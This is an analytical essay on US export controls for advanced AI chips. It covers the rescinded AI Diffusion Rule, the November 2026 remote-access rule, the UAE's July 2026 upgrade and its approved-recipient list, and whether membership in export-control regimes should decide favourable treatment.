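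For Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse a licence. Everywhere else, including Poland, Brazil, Singapore and the UAE, the terms depended on quantity:

- Under another new exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s.
- Licensed sales would count towards a cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
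- A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with a separate allowance in each country. This started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to about 5 billion in 2027, or some 320,000 H100s.

BIS set the validated companies' allowances about a year behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from favoured destinations could apply for broader approval, but could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power in countries outside that group and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

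These caps never took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an analysis by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

### Eighteen months of selective enforcement

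The replacement took eighteen months, and BIS left the worldwide licence requirement in the EAR in the meantime. In June 2026 the regulation still required a licence to send an H100 to Germany, but BIS was enforcing the requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. This was essentially the 2023 arrangement. Exporters had to learn it from guidance because the regulation was stricter.

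The mismatch raised doubts about sales to Chinese companies operating abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for such companies into the same provision as the new worldwide requirement. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide part, exporters asked whether they could now sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia without a licence. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that they still needed one. It did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

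BIS had meanwhile become more lenient about some sales to China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits. Among other conditions, the chips had to be independently tested in the United States, and shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States. The change did not cover Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

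The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 would have exempted it from the licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE specifically. According to the Federal Register, companies there still needed a licence for advanced computing items unless BIS had approved the recipients. In every other A:5 country, membership of the group exempted most buyers from needing a licence.

### The November 2026 rule

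The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its replacement rule on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

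The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the old framework's exception for companies that make or store the chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The destination-based licence requirement reverts to covering Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

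The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then added five countries by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justified the choice by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Singapore was added despite being in A:6, which would have exempted it if it had been in one of the D groups.

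Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence in these five countries if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence. A Brazilian or German company would need one for the same data centre, even though Germany belongs to all four regimes and German companies need no licence for chips in Germany.

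#### Data centres with Chinese customers

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips could often rent them remotely in another country, so no chip had to be exported to China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

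The new rule narrows that opening. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit applies to the combined computing power that linked data centres provide to these customers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work across sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on the customers after receiving the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

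This control applies in every country, including those in A:5. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a downgrade of a country's status under US export controls. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. The threat of a downgrade applies to regime members and non-members alike, and it gives Washington a way to press governments to control AI chips even though no regime requires them to.

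#### Where Wassenaar membership still counts

One part of the chip rules does use regime membership. A factory making advanced logic chips must presume that they fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. One way to overcome this presumption is to rely on a datasheet from an approved or "authorised" chip designer. Under the text BIS published in February 2025, a designer could be authorised if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a country in A:1 or A:5, had no disqualifying link to Macau or a D:5 country, and agreed to supply information that the factory would report to BIS. A designer from Mexico, which is in A:1 but not A:5, met the location test through Wassenaar membership alone, while a designer from Singapore did not meet the test.

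From April 2026, designers also had to apply for approval by name, and they could remain authorised for only 180 days after applying. The November rule further narrows the options depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Membership helps a designer under these provisions, but it does not give its country access to AI chips.

### Brazil and the UAE

In July 2026 BIS exempted approved recipients in the UAE from the licence requirement for AI chips, although the UAE belongs to no export-control regime. Four months later it imposed a licence requirement on Brazil, a member of two regimes.

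The table shows how the rules treated a data-centre chip such as the H100 when the buyer had no Chinese parent and did not serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

| Destination | Regimes it belongs to | October 2023 rule | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All four | No licence | Exception for companies from favoured places | No licence |
| Poland | All four | No licence | Limits on quantity | No licence |
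| Taiwan | None | No licence | Exception for companies from favoured places | No licence |
| Brazil | Missile regime and Nuclear Suppliers Group | No licence | Limits on quantity | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Singapore | None | No licence | Limits on quantity | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Licence | Limits on quantity | Licence, except for approved recipients |

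Brazil and the UAE have moved in opposite directions, but their positions are now fairly similar. In both countries, an ordinary local company needs a licence, but certain recipients do not. The main difference is that the exemption in Brazil is limited to American-owned companies, while in the UAE it also covers the government and some local companies.

Brazil's treatment is weaker evidence against using regime membership as a test than it first appears. The two regimes Brazil belongs to cover missiles and nuclear goods, and a country can control both well while paying little attention to shipments of AI servers. BIS may have had good reason to worry about chips passing through Brazil without doubting the country's record in either regime. But the same reasoning limits what membership could have shown about the UAE, since even joining all four regimes would not have required it to control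 AI chips.

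## What the United States granted the United Arab Emirates in July 2026

In July 2026 BIS allowed some recipients in the UAE to receive a wide range of controlled goods under License Exception STA, and some to receive AI chips without a licence. Government agencies and eight American companies qualify for both, two Emirati companies qualify only for the chips, and other Emirati companies qualify for neither. BIS also took the UAE off two lists of destinations of concern, which helps buyers across the country.

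The rule took effect on 10 July, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. For most goods, BIS kept the licence requirements and gave exporters more exceptions to them. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the rule would ease exports of AI chips, military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft. Some press coverage went further and described such goods as licence-free for the UAE, which overstates the change, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

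### The UAE's earlier status

Before July, the UAE was in Country Groups B, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles). Group B gave exporters several licence exceptions. GBS covered certain items controlled under national security column 2. LVS covered low-value shipments of some items controlled for national security or for chemical and biological reasons. TSR covered some software and technology if the recipient gave a written assurance about reexporting them or products made with them. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms that exporters can still use GBS and LVS where an item's entry on the control list allows them.

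The D listings ruled out or narrowed other exceptions. The Federal Register gives the example of a company that wants to show a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons at a defence trade fair in the UAE. The exception for temporary exports normally covers goods sent abroad for display, but it did not cover this drone. Exceptions for government users and for reexports from certain countries were also mostly unavailable for items controlled for missile-technology reasons. BIS limited several other exceptions, including those for aircraft and ships, travellers' baggage and cybersecurity tools.

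Because the UAE was in D:4, even goods that would not otherwise need a licence sometimes required one. An exporter had to get a licence if it knew that a buyer in the UAE would use its product in a rocket or drone able to fly at least 300 km, or in one whose range and payload were unknown. Americans who helped with such projects faced similar restrictions.

BIS lifted these restrictions when it removed the UAE from D:3 and D:4. The company can now take its drone to the trade fair under the exception for temporary exports, if it meets that exception's other terms. A supplier no longer needs a licence merely because an Emirati buyer is building a long-range drone, although a separate restriction still covers missiles that would carry weapons of mass destruction. The changes do not depend on a list of approved recipients, so private companies can benefit as well as the government.

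More licence exceptions are available now that the United Arab Emirates has left the D groups, but leaving them did not take anything off the control list. Selling a missile-controlled item to an Emirati company still requires a licence or an exception.

### A narrower form of A:5 status

BIS marked the UAE's entry in Country Group A:5 with a footnote that limits STA to approved recipients. An exporter can use STA to ship to any buyer in Germany that meets the general conditions, but for shipments to the UAE, the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and every end user must be in Supplement No. 8, the new list of approved recipients. A distributor or shipping agent that only buys or handles the goods along the way does not have to be listed.

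Although the UAE is in A:5, unlisted companies there cannot receive under STA even the less sensitive items that A:6 countries can. An American company could use STA to send its four-hour survey drone to an ordinary buyer in Singapore, which is in A:6, but it would need an individual licence to send the same drone to an unlisted company in Dubai.

Approved recipients get terms much closer to Germany's. They can receive items controlled for national security, regional stability, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear non-proliferation and crime control, along with a category BIS calls "significant items". The exporter must still follow STA's usual procedure, including getting a signed statement from the buyer. STA can also cover sharing controlled technology with Emirati nationals, which US rules treat as an export to the UAE wherever it happens.

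BIS left missile technology off this list of reasons. In January it had opened STA to some missile-controlled civilian drones going to A:5 countries, but it does not explain in the July rule whether approved Emirati recipients can also receive them under STA.

BIS expects STA to help the UAE obtain certain military items, commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for oil and gas production, desalination, civil nuclear power and semiconductor packaging. But most of the companies that would use this equipment are not on the list. State-owned corporations run much of the UAE's oil and nuclear industry, and BIS does not count them as part of the government. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, BIS had also not publicly approved any Emirati commercial space company, so private satellite operators and government-owned enterprises still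 needed licences. Unless BIS adds these companies to the list, only government agencies and the eight American companies can use STA in the UAE.

The UAE's new status also affects Emirati investment in the United States. Foreign investors must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews deals for security risks, before making certain investments in companies with sensitive technology. This requirement depends partly on whether exporting the technology to the investor would require a licence. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that Emirati investors must now notify CFIUS in fewer cases because BIS eased some of those licence requirements.

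### AI chips without a licence

Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that approved recipients of AI chips need neither a licence nor a licence exception. Licence exception STA comes with conditions. For example, an exporter sending a thermal camera under STA must collect a signed statement from the buyer, while the July rule requires no such statement for a shipment of AI servers.

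The rule doesn't limit how many chips approved recipients can receive, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped most sales to the UAE. BIS wrote in July that the new access would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the rule has no provision to guarantee this, such as the cap tied to US sales that BIS applies to some chips going to China. The recipients may have made security commitments to Washington in separate agreements, but the rule does not contain any.

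Approval does not override the EAR's restrictions on dangerous end uses and named end users, so an exporter still has to check what the recipient will do with the chips.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for chips. For the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, BIS kept that requirement by adding the UAE by name to the regulation. For the more powerful chips in 3A090.a, it simply announced that it would keep enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the UAE.

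### Who is on the list

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Supplement No. 8 has three categories of recipient: government agencies, other Emirati recipients and American AI companies. The table also includes MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that BIS favours but has not put on the list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | License Exception STA |
|---|---|---|
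| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Available |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts | Not available |
| MGX | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably | Not available |
| State-owned corporations and other unlisted companies | Licence | Not available |

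The government's approval does not cover its contractors or grant recipients. A private company that runs a ministry's data centre therefore needs its own approval if it is an end user of the chips.

The eight American companies received STA as well as chips so that they could equip data centres. BIS mentions security equipment such as thermal cameras, which might otherwise have needed a separate licence even when the servers did not. Other American companies have to apply for approval. In this respect the UAE's terms are stricter than those BIS gave Brazil in November, which exempt all US-headquartered companies from this requirement.

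G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose past ties to China have worried members of Congress, and Core42 is its cloud-computing business. BIS approved both for chips but not for licence exception STA. The approval for American companies covers their subsidiaries, but the entry for G42 lists only one, G42 Cloud Technology, so G42's other subsidiaries could not safely assume they were covered.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that the two must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. It did not explain how they could become US companies, such as by moving their headquarters or selling a majority of their shares to American investors. The list also contains no guarantee that they would keep their approval automatically if they became US companies.

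BIS made a vaguer promise to MGX, saying it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX therefore has a better chance of obtaining chips than an ordinary applicant, but each export still needs a licence, which BIS can refuse or attach conditions to. BIS did not mention other goods.

### How a company gets approved

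A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a procedure that exporters also use to ask how the EAR apply to them. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision also specifies whether the approval covers chips, STA or both. BIS must tell the company the result within another five days and, if the application is approved, start adding the company to the list.

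The rule sets no deadline for finishing that last step. It also gives no formal role to the Defense Department, which normally helps review licence applications.

BIS says it will judge applications for STA case by case, based on US national security and foreign policy interests, and will consider the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record. It has not published a minimum standard. BIS could therefore refuse an Emirati company for foreign policy reasons even if the company has excellent internal controls.

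Approval under Supplement No. 8 can cover many later sales, so BIS does most of its checking when it approves the recipient.

### Servers and a thermal camera for three buyers

Suppose an American company has orders from three buyers in the UAE in August 2026: a ministry, G42 and a private Emirati logistics company that is not on the list. Each wants AI servers whose chips fall under 3A090.a and a high-performance thermal camera that falls under 6A003. The company could use STA to send this kind of camera to Germany but not to Singapore.

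The company can export the servers to the ministry without a licence. It can export the camera under licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), with the usual signed statement. It must report the camera sale to the US government because the camera is on Wassenaar's Sensitive List and the UAE is not a Wassenaar member.

G42 can also receive the servers without a licence, provided they arrive before its approval expires. It cannot receive the camera under STA, and GBS and LVS do not lift the camera's regional stability control, so the company has to apply for a licence for the camera. Yet the servers are likely to be far more valuable to a buyer that wants to train advanced AI models.

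The logistics company needs a licence for both products.

If the ministry buys the servers and hires the logistics company to use them for a government project, the logistics company is an end user, so the exporter needs a licence even though the ministry is on the list. A licence is also needed if the ministry receives the servers first and passes them to the company later, because the requirement covers transfers within the UAE. If the logistics company only carries the servers from the port to the ministry, it does not have to be on the list.

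### How many licences BIS expects to save

BIS estimated that the July rule would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. It counts about half an hour of paperwork for each, so the saving is only 25 hours a year, worth $950. BIS also expects exporters to spend more time on licence exceptions, which it estimates take an average of an hour and a half per submission.

These figures leave out the time an exporter spends waiting for a decision, which can matter much more than the time spent filling in the form. They are also a poor guide to the quantity of goods, since one application can cover thousands of chips. BIS attributed the reduction to the additional licence exceptions, so the estimate may not count applications for AI chips, which approved recipients can now receive without an exception. The small number is therefore weak evidence that the rule will have little effect.

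### BIS's reasons and the 2025 agreement

BIS justified the change mainly on security and trade grounds. The UAE has worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its armed allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. According to the Federal Register, the UAE played a key role in advancing US interests during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. It is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS values its investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

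BIS also called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. It cited the country's system for checking imports, exports and transshipments of sensitive goods, and the American export control officer stationed there to work with local authorities. Of BIS's reasons, this is the closest to what a regime would consider before admitting a country. But BIS gave no figures for the UAE's inspections, licence refusals or prosecutions, and did not compare the UAE's controls with those of other countries. It also did not discuss the UAE's absence from all four regimes.

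The rule's design suggests that BIS was still concerned about diversion. BIS acknowledged that illicit procurement networks could exploit the UAE's favourable status and its busy ports and airports, and it kept the list of approved recipients. If BIS had considered the country's own controls sufficient, it could have given ordinary Emirati companies the same access to STA as German ones.

For the AI chips, BIS relied on a framework for AI cooperation that the two governments announced in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They also announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus there. BIS describes the framework as an agreement on critical technologies, including AI and semiconductors, and considers the licence-free access to chips "consistent with" it. The rule does not list what either government promised, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement required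 access on these terms or only encouraged it.

It is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The reasons BIS gave mostly describe cooperation and investment that already existed. The clearest new demand in the rule is that G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again.

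BIS settled the UAE's terms before it had decided on a general AI chip policy for most other countries. On 14 July, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would work on new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis.

### Changes since July

The online text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) still listed the same two Emirati and eight American companies as recipients in late August.

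The November rule on remote access affects G42 and Microsoft even though BIS's summary of it does not mention the UAE. Its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale is one of the end-use restrictions that approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override. G42 and Microsoft can therefore receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence for most purposes, but they generally need one to rent out computing power to Chinese companies on that scale.

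The same rule leaves some doubt about sales to unlisted buyers. In July, BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement to keep controlling exports of 3A090.a chips to the UAE, but it rescinded that requirement in November. Its replacement, as Morrison Foerster explains, covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five named countries. The UAE is not in those groups or among the five countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not mean to free every Emirati company from the licence requirement. It described the controls on the five countries as coming "in addition to the current license requirements". It would also make little sense to let unlisted companies buy the most powerful chips freely while requiring a licence for the weaker ones in 3A090.b. But BIS did not mention the UAE in its summary of the changes, so the legal basis for controlling the most powerful chips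 is less clear than it was in July.

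## The case for requiring regime membership

The UAE is the only country in Country Group A:5 that belongs to no export-control regime, and Squire Patton Boggs says its status "sits oddly" for that reason. A strict rule would never give a non-member an exception as broad as the full use of License Exception STA. A more moderate rule would presume that non-members don't qualify, but let a country overcome that presumption with good evidence.

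Sources more often describe the strict view as past American practice than recommend it. When BIS moved India into A:5 in 2018, The Hindu reported that the United States had traditionally reserved this treatment for members of all four regimes. Zafar Iqbal Cheema, the president of a Pakistani research institute, made the same point and said Washington had again made an exception for India, according to Dawn (2018). Pakistan has also applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so Pakistani analysts had a reason to want one rule for both countries.

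Both accounts make the old practice sound stricter than it was. Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia have had full STA treatment since 2011 without belonging to the Missile Technology Control Regime. A rule that matched BIS's practice before July 2026 would require membership in only three of the four regimes.

American officials thought partly in terms of regime membership. In comments on GAO's *Export Controls* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department wrote that its reforms would let the government concentrate on destinations of greater concern than "our NATO allies and other multiregime partners".

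### What an exception gives up

Before deciding whether to license a sale, US officials check the buyer and the other parties against watch lists, intelligence and past licences, and sometimes visit the buyer's site. GAO found that under STA, Commerce did not review the sale beforehand and vetted the parties only after the goods had shipped. Commerce could still investigate and punish a violation, but stopping the goods from travelling further depends largely on the receiving country's licensing and customs officers, who can stop only what their own law controls.

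The State Department has long let exporters send many military items to Canada without a licence, but it cut this exemption back in April 1999 because some goods had gone on to other countries. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) lists 19 criminal investigations and seizures, including three diversions to China, Iran and Pakistan. In one case, an American defence company sent communications equipment to its plant in Canada and then on to Pakistan without US approval. Canada later extended its controls to everything on the US list of military goods, began registering the people and companies eligible to receive them, and required US approval for reexports. The State Department broadened the exemption again in May 2001.

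Canada belonged to all four regimes in 1999, yet its controls still differed from American ones. A defender of the membership test can answer that the goods Canada had to add were on the American list but not on its own. A member has already promised to control the goods on a regime's list.

### What membership adds

*Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, a guide from DTSA, the US Defense Department's technology-security agency, describes members of the missile regime as committed to a common export policy for a common list of goods. Wolf, who oversaw BIS's licensing rules during the Obama administration, says in *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament* that until US allies imposed new controls on Russia, they were reluctant to control items that no regime listed, or lacked the legal authority to do so. If Wolf is right, the regimes' lists are a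 fair guide to what a member's officials will check.

Members also receive notices of sales that other governments have refused. If a Polish trader asks to resell an American camera to a firm, and Germany recently refused a sale to that firm, Polish officials can know about the refusal. Officials in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member, would know only if a member chose to tell them.

Among dual-use goods, Wassenaar's notices cover only items on the Sensitive List, and A:6 countries cannot receive most of those items under STA. The notices are therefore a better reason to require membership for A:5 countries than for A:6 countries.

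Every existing member of a regime must agree to admit a new one, so a member country has also satisfied governments other than Washington. BIS can put a country in A:5 on its own judgement, which leaves more room for favouritism or the suspicion of it. Leber and colleagues suggest that the UAE may have benefited from the Trump family's financial ties, through a cryptocurrency firm, to the royal owner of G42. A fixed membership requirement would make such suspicions easier to answer.

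### Equal treatment and a reason to reform

Requiring membership also lets a government apply the same test to all its partners. The regimes that followed CoCom were open to a wider group of states and did not target particular countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. In criticising US nuclear policy towards India, the Arms Control Association's *Obama's India Nuclear Blind Spot* (2016) argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend on "universal compliance with rules". The same concern applies to licence exceptions, since each special case makes the next request harder to refuse.

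Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE received, and doubt that a rule favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia can last. They don't propose requiring regime membership, but with such a requirement BIS could tell Saudi Arabia what it had to do to qualify, instead of having to explain why one Gulf partner qualifies and another doesn't.

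The prospect of better treatment might also persuade outsiders to improve their controls. India joined the missile regime in June 2016, Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Australia Group* (2018), the Australia Group said India had shown "the will to implement rigorous controls" and the capacity to adapt its national system. India's foreign ministry hoped joining would strengthen its case for admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

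This praise is weaker support than it appears because it came from the group that had just admitted India, and India had already received a major concession, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver. According to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF, 2018), an Indian think tank, the waiver encouraged India to seek membership of all four regimes. India received the exception before it applied, whereas a membership test assumes that a country joins first and benefits afterwards.

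BIS has also rewarded reform directly. In 2011 it moved Albania and Croatia into the most favoured tier for exports of high-performance computers, citing the reforms they had made to join NATO and their adoption of global export-control standards, according to Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau June 2011* (2011). Croatia belonged to three regimes by then, but Albania belonged to none, so BIS could create an incentive without requiring membership.

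### How the EU, Japan and South Korea choose destinations

Other suppliers also favour regime members. The EU's broadest general licence for dual-use goods, EU001, covers exports of most items on the EU's control list to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of these countries belong to all four regimes except Iceland, which belongs to three, and Liechtenstein, which shares a customs area with Switzerland. But EU001 excludes Argentina, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine, which also belong to all four.

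Some of the EU's narrower general licences cover non-members. Under certain conditions, exporters can return repaired goods to the UAE or send goods there temporarily for a trade fair. Another licence lets companies share some software and technology with related companies in countries such as Israel, Malaysia and Singapore. The EU therefore comes closest to requiring regime membership in its broadest licences, where it gives up the most control.

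Japan is closer to the strict view. Its most favoured destinations, once known as the "white list" and now as Group A, are 27 countries that belong to all four regimes. Besides Japan, the only other members of all four are Türkiye and Ukraine, and Japan includes neither in Group A. It also leaves out EU countries such as Estonia and Romania, which are outside the missile regime.

| Destination | Regimes it belongs to | US: A:5 | EU: EU001 | Japan: Group A |
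|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | All four | Yes | No | Yes, except 2019–2023 |
| Türkiye | All four | Yes | No | No |
| Iceland | All except Wassenaar | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | All except the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Yes, with STA for approved entities only | No | No |

Japan removed South Korea from the group in August 2019, a month after it began requiring individual licences for three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japan said it had lost trust in South Korea's export controls and that the two governments had stopped holding regular talks about them. South Korea called the measures retaliation for its courts' rulings that Japanese companies must compensate victims of wartime forced labour. South Korea belonged to all four regimes throughout the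 dispute. Japan restored South Korea to the group in July 2023, after relations had improved.

South Korea had adopted something close to the strict view, with rules that defined its favoured group as the members of all four regimes. In September 2019 it created a separate category for members whose controls it considered unsound, and put only Japan in it. It restored Japan's status in April 2023.

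Most of the favoured countries are also allies or close partners, so the EU and Japanese lists can't show how much membership alone mattered. South Korea's old rule is better evidence, because membership was the stated test. But as soon as Japan and South Korea fell out, both governments wanted to be able to exclude a member.

### Vetoes and exporters that cannot join

The main objection to a strict membership requirement is that a country capable of controlling its exports may be unable to join for unrelated reasons. A single member government can block an applicant. Biswas recounts that the United States has backed India's membership of all four regimes since 2010, but India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Hindu attributes this mainly to political opposition from China.

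Hibbs (2017), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the group avoided geostrategic confrontation for about twenty years, until the 1990s, but that rivalries among the United States and its allies, Russia, and China have since entered its discussions, largely because of India.

A defender of the membership test can point out that China's objection has some basis in the group's own criteria, since India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Biswas replies that treaty membership is a poor indicator of a country's commitment and should not count for much in India's case. Either way, outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is refusing on principle or for strategic reasons, because it can cite the treaty while acting for other reasons.

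Cyprus remains outside Wassenaar largely because Türkiye opposes its admission. Taiwan cannot realistically apply, because most regime members do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and bases its own control list on the EU's. A strict membership rule would bar it from Country Group A:5 however well it enforced that list.

The rule would also give other regime members some influence over American policy. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, so it could keep a US partner out of A:5 by blocking that country's admission to the regime. If the rule required all four memberships, China could do the same through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rule would also give little incentive to reform to countries with no prospect of joining, and membership of the regimes has largely stagnated since the 2010s, according to Nonproliferation E-Learning's *Multilateral instruments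 and standards for dual use export controls*.

Supporters of a strict rule can reasonably reply that exclusion from A:5 mostly means extra time and paperwork, since exporters can still apply for a licence to sell to Taiwan and narrower exceptions remain available. They might accept some unfairness in return for a rule that diplomats can't bend for a friendly country. This argument is less convincing when Russia is blocking that country's membership, because Washington would then be letting a rival decide which of its partners had to wait.

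Another objection is that members keep what Wolf calls "national discretion" over licensing, so a member may control the right goods and still approve a customer that the United States would refuse. In *COCOM's daughter*, Wolf and Weinstein argue that governments need a new regime for present-day security and human rights concerns that go beyond traditional non-proliferation. Their argument weakens the case for a membership test most where the US concern is China's access to technology. The test is of little use for AI chips, because none of the regimes appears to control them for their AI performance.

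### What a non-member would have to show

The moderate view avoids most of these problems by letting a country prove in other ways what membership would have suggested. Its law would have to cover the same goods as members' laws. It would need a way to learn of other governments' licence refusals, and ideally someone other than the government granting the exception would have examined its controls. Taiwan can't join a regime, but it could meet the first condition and negotiate the second.

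BIS has made only part of this case for the UAE. It described the country's control system, and its list of approved recipients restores some of the advance vetting that an exception normally removes. But the Federal Register notice does not explain how Emirati officials would learn of refusals by other suppliers, and it cites no outside assessment of their work. On the strict view, BIS should not have put the UAE in A:5, but on the moderate view it could still justify the decision by publishing better evidence.

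The moderate view still lets BIS favour a partner for unrelated reasons if BIS alone decides when a country has overcome the presumption. A requirement that BIS publish its evidence and apply the same conditions to the next applicant would limit that freedom, but BIS has not adopted one.

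## The case for judging a country's own export controls

Another approach is to judge a country by its own export-control law, licensing and enforcement, whether or not it belongs to a regime. On this view, membership is only a sign that a country's controls are sound, and BIS can examine the controls directly. This would help non-members with capable systems, such as Taiwan, but regime members would have to meet the same standard. The United States has used versions of this test twice, for countries outside CoCom in the late 1980s and for a few new technologies since 2024.

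### Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act

By the 1980s, newly industrialising countries could make many of the goods that CoCom's members kept from the Soviet bloc. The members had to either decontrol those goods or bring the new suppliers into the system, according to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the US National Academies.

Congress offered these suppliers easier access to American technology. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the State Department led negotiations with countries outside CoCom. If a country agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to it like exports to a CoCom member, even if the country did not join.

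CoCom had outlined five elements of an effective control programme, and American officials promised benefits as a country put them in place:

- import certificates and proof of delivery;
- control over reexports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries;
- control over the country's own exports of listed goods;
- cooperation with checks before a licence and after a shipment;
- cooperation on enforcement, including the policing of transshipment and free-trade zones.

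To meet this standard, a government had to cooperate with checks on its companies and help catch violators, in addition to copying a control list.

American officials treated the benefits as bargaining tools and granted them in stages. There were nine benefits, including one still in draft for trade among CoCom members.

| Country | First benefit | Benefits by late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | Eight |
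| Finland | August 1987 | Eight |
| Austria | December 1987 | Four, with more expected by the end of the year |
| Sweden | July 1987 | Three |
| Singapore | October 1987 | Two |
| South Korea | None yet | None, with two due in late 1990 |

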